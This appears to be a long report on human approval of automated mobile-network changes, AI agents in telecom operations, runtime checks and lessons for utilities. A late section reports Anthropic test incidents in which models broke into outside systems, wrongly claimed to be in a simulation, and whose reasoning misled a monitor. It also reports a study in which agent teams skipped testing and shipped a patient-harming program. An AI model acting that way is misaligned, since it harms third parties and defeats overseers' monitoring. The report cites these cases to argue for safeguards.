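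Some operators may have removed the approval step mainly because they had no practical alternative. In one Nokia case study, a function that maintains neighbour lists made more than 200,000 changes before and during a single event. Approving them at ten seconds each would have taken an engineer over 550 hours. Elisa's data traffic had grown 20-fold since 2007 while its staff numbers stayed the same. Under such pressure, safeguards could influence how an operator removed the approval step more than whether it did.

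Safeguards have not persuaded every operator. According to Nokia's undated blog post *Machine Learning*, some still choose to run SON in a way that requires experienced engineers to intervene. These operators could presumably buy the same safeguards as Nokia's other customers.

Academic research doesn't yet show which safeguards matter most. *From Data to Deployment* reviewed 72 studies of network tuning published between 2022 and 2026, and 45 of them only analysed data offline. None of the 72 qualified for the review's demanding category of sustained live control, in which software repeatedly changes a commercial network by itself while someone monitors the effect on service and documents how to reverse the changes.

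## How much network control runs without human approval today?

No operator or industry body seems to publish the share of network changes that software makes without approval. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, introduced the closest substitute, a scale of autonomy levels from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). Large operators most often place themselves at level 2, and some also report individual functions at level 4.

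### Who observes, decides and acts

3GPP has its own version of the scale. Its *Concepts and background* sorts the work of running a network into awareness, analysis, decision, execution and "intent handling" (turning a goal into detailed rules and checking whether the network met that goal). The table follows 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level*, which applies the scale to network optimization. "Shared" means the software does only part of the work, or does it within rules people have specified.

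| Level | Observe | Analyse | Decide | Act | Handle goals and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Shared | People | People | Shared | People |
| 2 | Shared | Shared | People | Software | People |
| 3 | Software | Shared | Shared | Software | People |
| 4 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Shared |
| 5 | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

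3GPP's *Autonomous network level for radio network coverage optimization* describes one task, in which the operator's goal can be a limit on weak coverage in an area. Suppose the limit for a district is 3%, and a new office block has raised weak coverage there from 2% to 5%.

- **Level 2:** The software collects the measurements, finds the weak streets and traces the problem to an antenna that the building now blocks. An engineer works out that tilting a neighbouring antenna up by two degrees would help, and decides to do it. The software then moves the antenna.
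- **Level 3:** The software also compares possible tilts, chooses two degrees and makes the change. Engineers have written the rules beforehand, such as what counts as a weak signal and how far an antenna may move.
- **Level 4:** Engineers specify the 3% limit, perhaps with some guidance on how to interpret it. The software works out the rules, makes the change and checks whether the district is back under 3%.

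In 3GPP's classification, engineers approve changes at level 2 but not at level 3. TM Forum's levels are less clear about approval. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) allows closed loops at level 2 for specific units under fixed rules, which seems to include automatic neighbour relations (ANR). But it also describes level 3 as a stage where machines assist human decisions and still rely on human oversight. An operator's level is therefore only a rough guide to whether its staff approve changes.

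### Where operators place themselves

In January 2026, Analysys Mason surveyed 50 large operators for a study commissioned by Ericsson. Of the 50, 29 (58%) placed themselves at level 2 and 7 (14%) at level 3. The sample probably leans towards more advanced companies, because it included only operators with a radio access network (RAN) automation project in use, in a pilot or in development.

Their forecasts were much more ambitious. They expected the share at level 3 to reach 53% within two years. Within five years, half expected to be at level 4 and another 24% at level 5, where software would handle every situation by itself. Ericsson sells the kind of platform operators would need to reach these levels.

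Other surveys disagree even about the present. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports results from TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* draws on a joint survey with TM Forum. Clark's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) presents a survey by the research firm Heavy Reading for Tata Consultancy Services.

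| Survey | Reported position |
|---|---|
| TM Forum, 125 people at 80 companies | 21% at level 3 or above overall |
| Accenture | 79% at level 0 or 1 |
| IBM and TM Forum | Average of 1.9 across network domains; 6% at level 4 |
| Heavy Reading, 107 responses | A third of the largest carriers at level 5 in the RAN |

Accenture put 79% at level 0 or 1, while Analysys Mason put at least 72% at level 2 or 3, so the two firms must have asked different kinds of operators or applied the scale differently. Heavy Reading's result is the least plausible. In the same survey, only 21% of the largest carriers expected to be at level 5 in 18 months, apparently also in the RAN, so some would have to expect to drop to a lower level. It seems more likely that respondents understood level 5 differently.

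TM Forum's 21% was up from 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, that is a difference of two or three people and could easily be chance.

The forecasts also depend on whether operators are asked what they aim for or what they expect. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), 81% of operators aim for level 4 or above by 2030. Accenture found that only 22% expect to get there by then.

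### What happened to the 2025 pledges

Operators have made such forecasts before. In September 2023, five of them (AIS of Thailand, China Mobile, MTN Group, Orange and Telefónica) committed to level 4 autonomous networks by 2025, according to TM Forum (2023). Another 26 companies, many of them vendors, signed only a broader manifesto on common standards. Clark later wrote, incorrectly, that all 31 had committed to level 4.

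The five operators had not all promised the same thing. Orange's target covered "some processes". TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025* reports that China Mobile wanted level 4 for most processes in several parts of its network, starting from an average of 2.85. More operators soon joined, and Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted fourteen that had announced a target of level 4 by 2025 in some of their operations. But in the same month, TM Forum gave the target dates for such pledges as 2025 to 2027.

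At least three of the five kept their pledge, if one level 4 function was enough. Telefónica (2026) ended 2025 with 12 level 4 use cases in Spain, Brazil and Germany. China Mobile reported level 4 in its network operations centres. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* lists scores validated by TM Forum, including 4.0 for AIS for saving energy in the RAN. In November 2025, AIS scored 3.8 for managing RAN faults, up from 3.2 a year earlier.

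If the pledge meant a whole network, Telefónica missed it. The company now aims for an average level of 3.75 by 2028 and level 4 by 2030. Its technology chief says the work is moving faster in some countries than in others, according to *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (Le Maistre, 2026). The 12 use cases have little to do with the changes operators were slowest to trust. Two plan fibre and transmission networks, one is a virtual assistant that helps diagnose faults, and several maintain the core or internet network. Telefónica does not describe any of them as tuning handovers, antennas or the load between cells.

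### How one operator can be at level 4 and level 2

TM Forum's assessments grade a "scenario", which combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. An operator can therefore truthfully announce level 4 when only one scenario has reached it. Even then, the software may not handle everything in that scenario. At level 3, 3GPP's *Generic autonomous network level*, which covers fault management, requires the software to choose a repair only for "certain network faults".

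Scores differ widely by type of work. Since 2024, 45 operators have assessed themselves with TM Forum's tool. In Bain's analysis of the results, energy saving averaged 3.9, fault management 2.7 and network change management 1.9. The average for all scenarios assessed reached 3.7 in 2025, yet Bain puts most operators at level 1 to 2 across their whole networks. Operators choose which scenarios to assess and presumably start with those they have automated.

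TM Forum also validates some assessments, and by June 2026 it had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators. Some of the validated scores are below 4, including AIS's 3.8, although Telecoms Tech News counts each validation as a scenario that has reached level 4. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective and is revising it.

An average for the whole network avoids the problem of selection but does not show where people still make decisions. Telefónica measures four kinds of work in each of six parts of its network, or 24 combinations. It weights these combinations, but if they all counted equally, an operator with three at level 4 and 21 at level 2 would average only 2.25. Telefónica's 2028 target of 3.75 could then mean 18 combinations at level 4 and six at level 3, or 21 at level 4 and three at level 2, where people still make every decision.

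Some operators may exaggerate how automated their networks are. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) reports remarks by Kailem Anderson, an executive at Blue Planet, which sells network automation software. At FutureNet World 2026, an industry conference in London, he said that operators had publicly "bumped up" their positions to between levels 3 and 4, but that one extremely large North American carrier had privately acknowledged being between levels 1 and 2. He did not name the carrier, and a vendor benefits if operators believe they have a lot left to automate. Bain's data include no North American operators, so they can't confirm or refute his account of the carrier.

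His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza argued that automating one function does not bring an operator to level 4, which should span planning, service delivery and monitoring across the network. That standard is reasonable for a whole network but stricter than the one TM Forum uses for its certificates.

### What runs unattended

An engineering lead at a large North American operator gave Analysys Mason the clearest example of unattended control in the RAN. When a site fails, the operator's software tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to cover the gap, and "we just let it run", the lead said. 3GPP included this function, called outage compensation, in its early SON work. The interviewee was anonymous and could even work for the carrier Anderson described, because a network can run a few functions fully automatically and still be at level 1 or 2 overall.

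T-Mobile made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in the United States in January 2026. Its technology chief, John Saw, credited the company's autonomous network, but the number alone doesn't prove that nobody approved the changes. If each approval took ten seconds, a team of ten could have approved them all in just over eight hours.

Automated energy saving is also well established. Ericsson's software has managed the energy use of cells at the Danish operator TDC NET since May 2024, and has cut energy use per gigabyte by roughly 5% in the area it covers. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* describes the certification as the first in the world at that level.

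In Australia, NBN Co received a validated 4.0 in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband to homes. Ericsson, which supplied the system, says the system predicts the disruption, finds the cause, carries out a fix and can reverse it, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". Telecoms Tech News notes that this qualifier is important, since people may still handle cases outside the standard flow.

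### What still needs approval

Exception handling is the best-documented case. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus tracks 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from this work. Level 4 does not require operators to remove the reviewer.

People probably also make most decisions about changes to network equipment and configuration. Bain's analysis gave this work, which it calls "network change management", an average of 1.9, and below level 3 people normally make the decisions. The work ranges from setting up a service to upgrading the network, and includes the kinds of change that preceded the outages at Rogers and AT&T. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during such changes, but gives no figures. If that is right, operators have automated least in the area where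 staff mistakes cause the most damage.

Bain attributes the low score to old support systems, equipment from several vendors and data spread across departments, so it may not reflect distrust of the software. But trust probably plays some part, because TM Forum lists a willingness to hand over real-time control among the things most operators would need for fully automatic operation. Operators likewise use AI agents to analyse data and recommend actions, but letting the agents carry out decisions alone remains a longer-term aim, according to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026).

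No recent survey shows how many operators require human approval for handover tuning and load balancing, the functions at the centre of the early debate about SON. Some operators, such as Elisa, run them in a closed loop, and others don't.

### What operators would have to publish

A single percentage for the whole network would not show which kinds of change run without approval. Suppose an operator makes a million changes a month, of which 900,000 are neighbour-list updates that nobody approves. Staff approve 90,000 of the other 100,000, and the software makes the remaining 10,000 without approval. The operator could report that 91% of its changes were automatic, although staff approved 90% of the changes that weren't neighbour-list updates.

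To make closed-loop use measurable, operators would have to publish at least the following for each function:

- **Changes made with and without approval**, and what counts as one change, which Cisco left open in its figure of 8 billion actions. Approvals in bulk need a separate count, since an engineer who accepts 5,000 changes with one click has hardly reviewed them.
- **The share of cells and hours in closed loop.** A function may run by itself in one city, or only at night.
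- **Cases passed to a person**, and the reasons. Without this, nobody outside the company can tell how much the "standard flow" leaves out.
- **Changes reversed and proposals rejected**, with the effect on customers where the operator knows it.

Most operators could probably produce much of this information from existing records, because in 2010 they were already asking vendors to log every change. They have less reason to publish it, since a low level of automation or a high number of reversals could embarrass them. Outside checks would help. Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026) reports that TM Forum agreed in March 2026 to work with CAICT, a Chinese research institute, to validate level 4 automation in live networks in China. A validator with access to the change logs could count approvals directly instead of relying on an operator's own assessment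 of its level.

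## Do AI agents have to earn trust again?

Most of the SON functions that operators came to let run unsupervised change a few known settings by fixed rules. Some operators are now adding AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out several steps with software tools. An agent can work on problems that no rule covers, but this also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

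### One fault, three kinds of software

In the earlier fault, phones moving from cell A to cell B lose their connection because the handover comes too late. The cell individual offset (CIO) for that pair is 3 dB, and a higher value would make the phones change cells sooner.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization*, a paper by Ericsson researchers, describes a typical fixed SON rule that compares late handovers with early ones. The rule weights each problem by its seriousness, for example 1 for a lost connection and 0.1 for a ping-pong. Suppose the software counts 1,000 attempted handovers from A to B. Of these, 30 fail because they come too late, 5 because they come too early, and 50 are ping-pongs, which also count as early. The weighted total is 30 for late problems and 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10 for early ones. The difference of 20 is 2% of all attempts. This exceeds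 a tolerance of 1%, so the rule makes handover easier by 1 dB and measures again. An engineer can check this by hand, and the same counts always lead to the same change.

A learned controller can use the same counts and choose among the same three actions: up 1 dB, down 1 dB or no change. But it chooses based on patterns in recorded examples, and engineers can't tell why it chose an action by reading the trained model, as they can with a formula.

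An agent might receive only the goal of reducing dropped calls around cell A. It could check the counts, alarms and recent work records, and find that someone changed A's antenna two days ago. It might then propose undoing the change, which neither of the other programs could do. It could also misread the records and tilt the wrong antenna. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, point out that an agent's behaviour depends on how it plans, interprets the situation and uses its tools. This makes it hard to guarantee that its decisions will stay within expected limits.

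| | Fixed rule | Learned controller | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Move the CIO by 1 dB or leave it | The same | Anything its tools allow |
| Same input, same action? | Yes | Yes, if the model is frozen and makes no random choices | Not reliably |
| Explanation | The formula | Estimates of which inputs mattered | Readable text that may not give the real reason |
| Testing | Engineers can check every branch | Engineers can simulate many traffic conditions | Engineers can try only a sample of possible plans |

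More advanced software isn't necessarily better at a given task. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* notes that a program that optimizes an explicit goal can be easier to audit than a learned one. The paper also separates how software makes decisions from how much authority it has. An operator can let a simple rule act alone and require approval for a sophisticated agent.

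### What the learned controller gained

The Ericsson researchers trained their controllers by offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recorded decisions and their results without experimenting on a live network. Trial and error there would have been slow, because each CIO value has to stay in place for tens of minutes before the statistics are meaningful, and training usually takes thousands of trials. At half an hour each, 5,000 trials would take 104 days. Some of the values would also give customers worse service. A detailed simulator was too slow as well, because simulating 300 seconds of network time could take several hours.

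The researchers therefore recorded one set of simulated examples and reused it. The simulated network had seven base stations with three cells each. In some examples the CIO moved at random, in others it always rose or always fell, and in the rest it followed versions of the fixed rule. Each example had 17 steps, enough to cross the full range the researchers permitted, from −8 to +8 dB. The standard allows −24 to +24 dB, but they considered that unsafe in practice.

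They compared two learning methods with the fixed rule. A decision transformer learns to continue a sequence of measurements and actions so that it reaches a high total score. Conservative Q-learning estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the recorded data. The score was higher when early and late handover problems were less frequent.

Under traffic conditions like those in the training data, the decision transformer scored 1.2% higher than the rule, while conservative Q-learning at first scored 10.3% lower. It had learned the wrong behavior from examples that scored high because no connection happened to fail in the short simulation. After the researchers removed these examples by hand, it scored 0.2% higher than the rule. An operator might not notice similar flaws in its records before the controller went live.

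The researchers then tested both methods with phones moving at speeds that were absent from the training data. At a high traffic load, conservative Q-learning scored 7% higher than the rule, and the decision transformer scored 4% higher. At a medium load, which was also absent from the training data, conservative Q-learning scored 4% higher than the rule, and the decision transformer scored 1% lower. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test runs. The percentages are changes in the score, so a 7% gain does not mean 7% fewer dropped connections.

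When the decision transformer pursued the same goal as the rule, it ended within 1 dB of the rule's setting in the cases where the paper reports both. This suggests that a learned controller confined to small steps can be about as predictable in its effects as the rule it replaces. Its main advantage may be flexibility, since the researchers could retrain it on the same data for a different goal, such as keeping offsets close to zero, whereas the rule can only balance early problems against late ones. But they tuned only one type of cell pair and left all other offsets at zero, so the test didn't include the conflicts that arise when many pairs change together.

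### What operators let agents do

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian is the clearest published example of an agent that changes a live network. It uses Google's Gemini language models and went live in Germany in November 2025. A company announcement, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026), reports that the system "autonomously triggered" more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month.

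RAN Guardian consists of several agents. One searches online directories and social media for public events and estimates their size. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected crowd, monitors the network during the event and recommends changes. A third carries them out, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting the configuration, and records the results. Geelen described this process in the launch statement, which mentions no approval step, limits on settings or procedure for undoing a change. Such safeguards may exist, but outsiders can't tell which changes the agents are allowed to make or when a person has to step in.

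During the Carnival season in February 2026, RAN Guardian identified about 130 events, each expected to draw more than 10,000 people. It checked all 611 mobile sites that served them but adjusted only the five that reached peak load. Deutsche Telekom has not said how many of the first 100 or so corrective actions went well. Even if all of them did, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three.

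Deutsche Telekom's *Scaling Agentic AI for Self-Healing, Autonomous Networks* (2026) reports that the company took its system from concept to live deployment in nine months. Elisa's first closed loops took about four years, though Deutsche Telekom may have benefited from tools and data that Elisa had to build for itself. The planned successor, MINDR, would diagnose and fix faults across the whole network, including the core. In March 2026 it was not yet in production, and the company expected the first releases later that year.

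The Japanese operator NTT DOCOMO gave its agents less authority. Its *DOCOMO Begins Commercial Deployment of Agentic AI System for Network Maintenance* (2026) describes a system that went live on 4 February 2026 and analyses data from more than a million network devices. The system locates suspected faults and recommends actions to maintenance engineers. The company says it cuts the response time for complex failures by more than half.

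DOCOMO already had preconfigured automation that acts alone on failures with an established procedure. The agents work on the remaining failures, for which no procedure exists, and they advise people rather than act. This division is sensible because nobody has a record of how the agents perform on unfamiliar problems. DOCOMO's competitor KDDI also uses an agent as an adviser. According to KDDI's *Starting Operation of "Fault Recovery support Agent" Which Identifies Cause of Failure*, the agent presents the likely cause of a fault to operations staff.

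In June 2026, DOCOMO gave AI more control over a different task. *DOCOMO Becomes First in Japan to Deploy Nokia's AI-powered MantaRay AutoPilot* (NTT DOCOMO, 2026) explains that staff now set a target, such as a minimum data speed in an area, and Nokia's AI decides which settings to change and when. The AI sends instructions to the SON software that DOCOMO had introduced seven months earlier, which then reconfigures the base stations. A full cycle takes as little as 15 minutes, without manual intervention. Previously it ran once a day, and people had to work out which changes to make and measure their effect. DOCOMO does not describe this AI as a language-model agent, so it may be closer to the learned controller in the handover example.

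| System | Task | Who changes the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, RAN Guardian | Prepare for crowds and relieve busy sites | The agents, at least for some actions |
| DOCOMO, fault agents | Locate complex faults and recommend a remedy | Engineers |
| KDDI, fault agent | Identify the likely cause of a fault | Operations staff |
| DOCOMO, AutoPilot | Choose settings and timing to meet a target | Existing SON software, without approval |

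None of the four announcements describes software that makes a change itself once a person approves it, which is the arrangement most like open-loop SON.

In a January 2026 Analysys Mason survey that Ericsson commissioned, 47 of 50 operators planned to use AI agents to help coordinate several rApps within two years. The finding doesn't show whether the agents would act without approval, because an agent that only suggests which rApp should run first would count, as would one that controls all of them.

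In the survey, 74% of operators said their top reason for needing agents to turn goals into network settings was that agents could handle varied requests without someone programming every combination. But operators can't test an agent on every combination if there are too many to write out.

### Does trust have to restart?

Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet told Fierce Network that operators could validate earlier models over time, but that with agents "you need to restart the level of trust". One reason is that generative systems can invent facts or let errors compound. As a vendor, Blue Planet could benefit if operators decided they needed new products to manage this risk, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

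Compounding errors are a problem for software that works in many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). A fixed rule that makes one calculation and one change has fewer chances to go wrong.

An operator's existing evidence still has some value. Suppose a SON rule has made 100,000 small CIO changes without trouble. The operator then knows that the base stations apply such changes correctly and that a 1 dB step seldom does much harm when the rule chooses it. Both facts help if an agent uses the same tool, but they don't show that the agent will choose the right pair of cells or recognize when the real problem is a tilted antenna. Di Piazza is therefore largely right about the agent's judgement, but less so about the tools it uses.

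One reply to his argument, based on this distinction, is that operators can restrict an agent to tools they have already tested, limit the values it may set and make sure every change can be undone. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* recommends a similar separation, in which the language model proposes changes and other software verifies them, can reverse them and checks that the agent has authority to make them. DOCOMO's AutoPilot has part of this structure, because the AI chooses the changes and established SON software carries them out.

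Such limits reduce the loss from a mistake, so the operator needs a shorter record of safe changes before it removes the approval step. They also reduce what the agent can achieve. An agent that may only move a CIO by 1 dB can't restore the antenna in the example, and does hardly more than the fixed rule. An operator could let the agent act alone within the limits and require approval for anything else.

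As with SON, limits on each setting can allow a bad combination. An agent could raise the CIO from one cell to another within its limit while another program raises it in the opposite direction, causing phones to bounce between the two cells.

Trust could also vary over time instead of restarting from zero. In *Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks*, Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki (2026) propose a continuously updated trust score for each network function, based on security measures such as missing software patches. An operator could score an agent's decisions the same way. However, if a critical function's current and past scores both fall below the required level, the scheme can lower that level to keep the function running. This would be a poor rule for agents, because an agent that performed badly would then face a lower standard.

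### Checking each action before it takes effect

Runtime assurance checks a system's decisions while it is running, when testing beforehand can't cover every situation. Belter and Głąbowski trace it to the Simplex architecture for safety-critical systems, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when the advanced one behaves unsafely. In the handover example, the fixed rule could serve as the simpler controller and replace an agent's unsafe choice with its own.

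The two researchers propose a version for telecom networks, where many programs act on the same equipment. They illustrate it with an energy-saving program that wants to switch off a carrier, one of the radio channels a cell uses:

1. **The program proposes an action.** Traffic is low, so it asks to switch off the carrier.
2. **The check records the assumptions behind the proposal.** Traffic must stay below a threshold, the remaining capacity must be sufficient, and no other program may need the carrier. The check can take these conditions from the operator's rules and from the state of the network when the program made its decision. It doesn't need to know how the AI model reasons.
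3. **The check compares the assumptions with the current situation.** Another program has meanwhile predicted a rise in traffic and asked for more capacity. The proposal was reasonable when the program made it, but no longer is.
4. **The check chooses a response.** It can accept, modify, delay or reject the action. It considers which program has priority, how much harm the conflict could do, whether the action is reversible and how much time is left. Here it reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off, which saves some energy and keeps the capacity available.
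5. **The check can reverse an earlier action.** If the carrier was already off when the new prediction arrived, the check switches it back on. For this it needs a record of the previous state and a procedure for restoring it.

The decision, the check and the execution must also all fit within the time available to the control loop. If a loop has 100 milliseconds, and the decision takes 60 and the execution 20, then 20 are left for the check. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running quick checks before execution and slower analysis in the background. If time runs out, they suggest rejecting the lower-priority action by default. The checking work also grows quickly as control loops are added, since 10 loops form 45 pairs that could conflict and 100 form 4,950. Comparing only loops that share equipment or settings could reduce this work.

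Engineers have developed the Simplex principle for controllers based on neural networks and for groups of autonomous systems, but the telecom version is still a proposal. Belter and Głąbowski call their architecture initial and say that experiments must establish how fast it is and how well it scales. Researchers have tested parts of the idea in two separate simulations, neither of which included a language-model agent. In one, the triage method of Wadud and colleagues allowed, reduced, delayed or blocked power cuts. In the other, the verification method from Munich and Nokia planned which changes to undo.

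The check can also be wrong. Belter and Głąbowski acknowledge that the check's list of assumptions may be incomplete, especially for AI models whose behaviour varies greatly with the situation. If it has no data on roadworks that have diverted traffic past a site, it may approve a change that an engineer would have stopped.

### Does good behaviour in tests carry over?

An operator would normally test an agent in a simulator or laboratory before giving it access to customers' phones. Evidence from outside telecoms shows that such tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude language models, investigated four incidents in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given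 no warning of behaviour this serious. The company considers designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use to be an open research problem.

The incidents also show why an agent's explanation is weak evidence. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. It flagged only about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning, which led it to judge the actions harmless.

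A check on a network agent should therefore rely mainly on the proposed change and network measurements. The agent's reasoning can still be useful. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not mentioned it.

These incidents strengthen the case for starting with a small part of the live network and keeping checks in place after the trial. They can't be used to estimate how often telecom agents would fail, because the tests told the models to attack computer systems and left out the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

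### Who is responsible when several agents work together?

Coordinating rApps could involve several agents, each with a separate task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a team can act less safely than a single agent built on the same model. In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

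Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of nine, with one project manager and eight programmers. With the most capable model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With two less capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points.

The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' average advantage of 24 points shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

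Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, on software and consulting tasks, so agents that run a network may behave differently.

Radio engineers would nevertheless recognize the problem. One agent might switch off spare carriers to save energy while another moves phones away from a crowded cell. Both could complete their tasks within their limits without checking whether people in the district can still make calls.

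Putting one agent in charge of the whole network would conflict with the advice to keep each agent's powers narrow, because an agent that can change any setting could get any of them wrong. A possible compromise is to let the responsible agent block or reverse other agents' changes but not start new ones. That would limit the damage it could do, though it could still reverse a change the network needed. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this arrangement. In their experiments, the responsible agent could make repairs itself.

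## What does this record suggest for power, water and other critical infrastructure?

Mobile operators could learn from their mistakes partly because most bad radio settings do limited harm, and an engineer can restore the old value. Electricity and water companies run operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A wrong command can destroy equipment or injure people. The telecom record is therefore a better guide to utility tasks where mistakes also do limited harm and can be reversed.

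### How similar are the three systems?

| | Mobile radio settings | Electricity grid | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | Usually possible by restoring the old value | Staff can reconnect a line but can't quickly replace a burnt-out transformer | Staff can close a valve but can't recall water that people have drunk |
| Speed of feedback | Hours to days, because the statistics are noisy | Milliseconds for a short circuit, seconds for frequency | Seconds for pressure, about a day for bacterial tests |
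| Local trials | Easy in a few cells | Possible on a local line, but hardly for frequency, which the whole grid shares | Possible in one pressure zone or treatment line |
| Physical danger | Mostly failed emergency calls | Fire, electrocution, loss of power to hospitals | Poisoning, infection, burst mains |
| Likely claims after a failure | Lost service, fines | Also deaths, injuries and burnt property | Also illness |

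The largest difference from telecom is that reversing a bad change can come too late. A bad radio setting does its harm over time, so reversing it limits the damage. But if a bad setting makes a transformer overheat and burn, restoring the right one two hours later won't save the transformer, so a grid operator has to prevent that kind of error.

Water systems often leave time to correct an error before it reaches customers. In February 2021, the setting for lye at a treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw it happen on his screen and changed it back. The county sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. He blamed an intruder, though a former city manager later attributed the change to an employee's mistake. In either case, an upper limit on the setting, or a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous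 amount, would have protected customers even if nobody had been watching the screen.

When a system responds quickly, software can use the feedback sooner, but people have less time to check what the software does. Mobile operators usually have time to approve a change, but grid staff may have only seconds. The *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* from Texas RE, which monitors the reliability of the Texas grid, describes how data centres and other big electricity users can suddenly drop or swing their demand, limiting operators' ability to respond in real time.

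Utilities may also collect evidence more slowly than mobile operators. A program that plans a site's pumping once an hour makes 8,760 decisions a year. At that rate, one site would take 34 years to reach the 300,000 clean decisions from the earlier example. A hundred sites could produce the same number in four months, but their pipes, pumps and customers would have to be similar enough for results from one site to apply to the others.

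Power utilities can face greater liability for failures than telecom operators do. Failed emergency calls have been linked to deaths, as in the 2025 Optus outage, but a power line can start a fire that destroys a town. The Californian utility PG&E sought bankruptcy protection in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. An engineer at such a company has more to fear from a bad automatic decision than a telecom engineer who might miss a dropped-call target.

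### Closed loops that have run for decades

Grid operators have long let machines handle some of the most dangerous events on a grid because people would be too slow, so danger alone doesn't keep people in the loop.

A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a circuit breaker when the current suggests a fault. One common type follows this formula from an international standard:

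**trip time in seconds = T × 0.14 ÷ ((I/S)^0.02 − 1)**

Here I is the measured current, S is the threshold above which the relay starts to respond, and T is a multiplier that engineers choose. With T at 0.1, the relay trips after 1.0 second if the current is twice the threshold, and after 0.3 seconds if it is ten times the threshold. Engineers can give a second relay, closer to the power station, the same threshold and a T of 0.2. At ten times the threshold, the second relay waits 0.6 seconds, so it acts only if the relay nearer the fault has failed to clear the fault. These settings determine in advance which device acts first, a problem that SON functions had to solve with priorities and locks.

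Automatic generation control does a slower job. Every few seconds, a control centre calculates how much electricity its area is short of:

**shortfall = (scheduled export − actual export) + K × (scheduled frequency − actual frequency)**

Suppose an area should export 500 MW but exports only 450 MW, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60 Hz. Suppose also that K, the area's agreed contribution to restoring the frequency, is 800 MW per hertz. The shortfall is 50 + 800 × 0.02 = 66 MW, and the program signals generators to raise their total output by that much. (Engineers usually write the formula with the opposite sign and call the result the area control error.) Each generator's output changes only within an agreed range and at a limited speed, and staff can suspend the program.

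These loops became acceptable because they had properties that most SON products lacked in 2008. Each has a narrow purpose and fixed limits. An overcurrent relay, for example, can disconnect its line but can't redirect power across a region. The physics of a short circuit is well understood and doesn't change with a software update. Engineers can also test a relay before they rely on it by injecting a current and timing the response.

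Relays can still do great harm. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no short circuit, because the line's low voltage and high current resembled a distant fault. The US–Canada task force found that losing this line set off the cascade that left about 50 million people without power. Many other relays then operated as they were set to, much as Optus's routers did 20 years later. The industry tightened its rules for relay settings but still let relays act without approval, because waiting for approval would have left faults burning.

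The counterexample therefore supports automation that shares its four features. An AI agent that manages a control room has none of them. A learned controller that adjusts one valve could have most of them, although engineers can't calculate its decisions from a formula.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

Most of the AI in grid operations that companies have described publicly gives advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning tools that can give control-room staff information and recommendations in real time. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, has an application called aLLarMa that lets staff question a language model about alarms and operating data and explains its results in ordinary language. In both cases the staff decide what to do.

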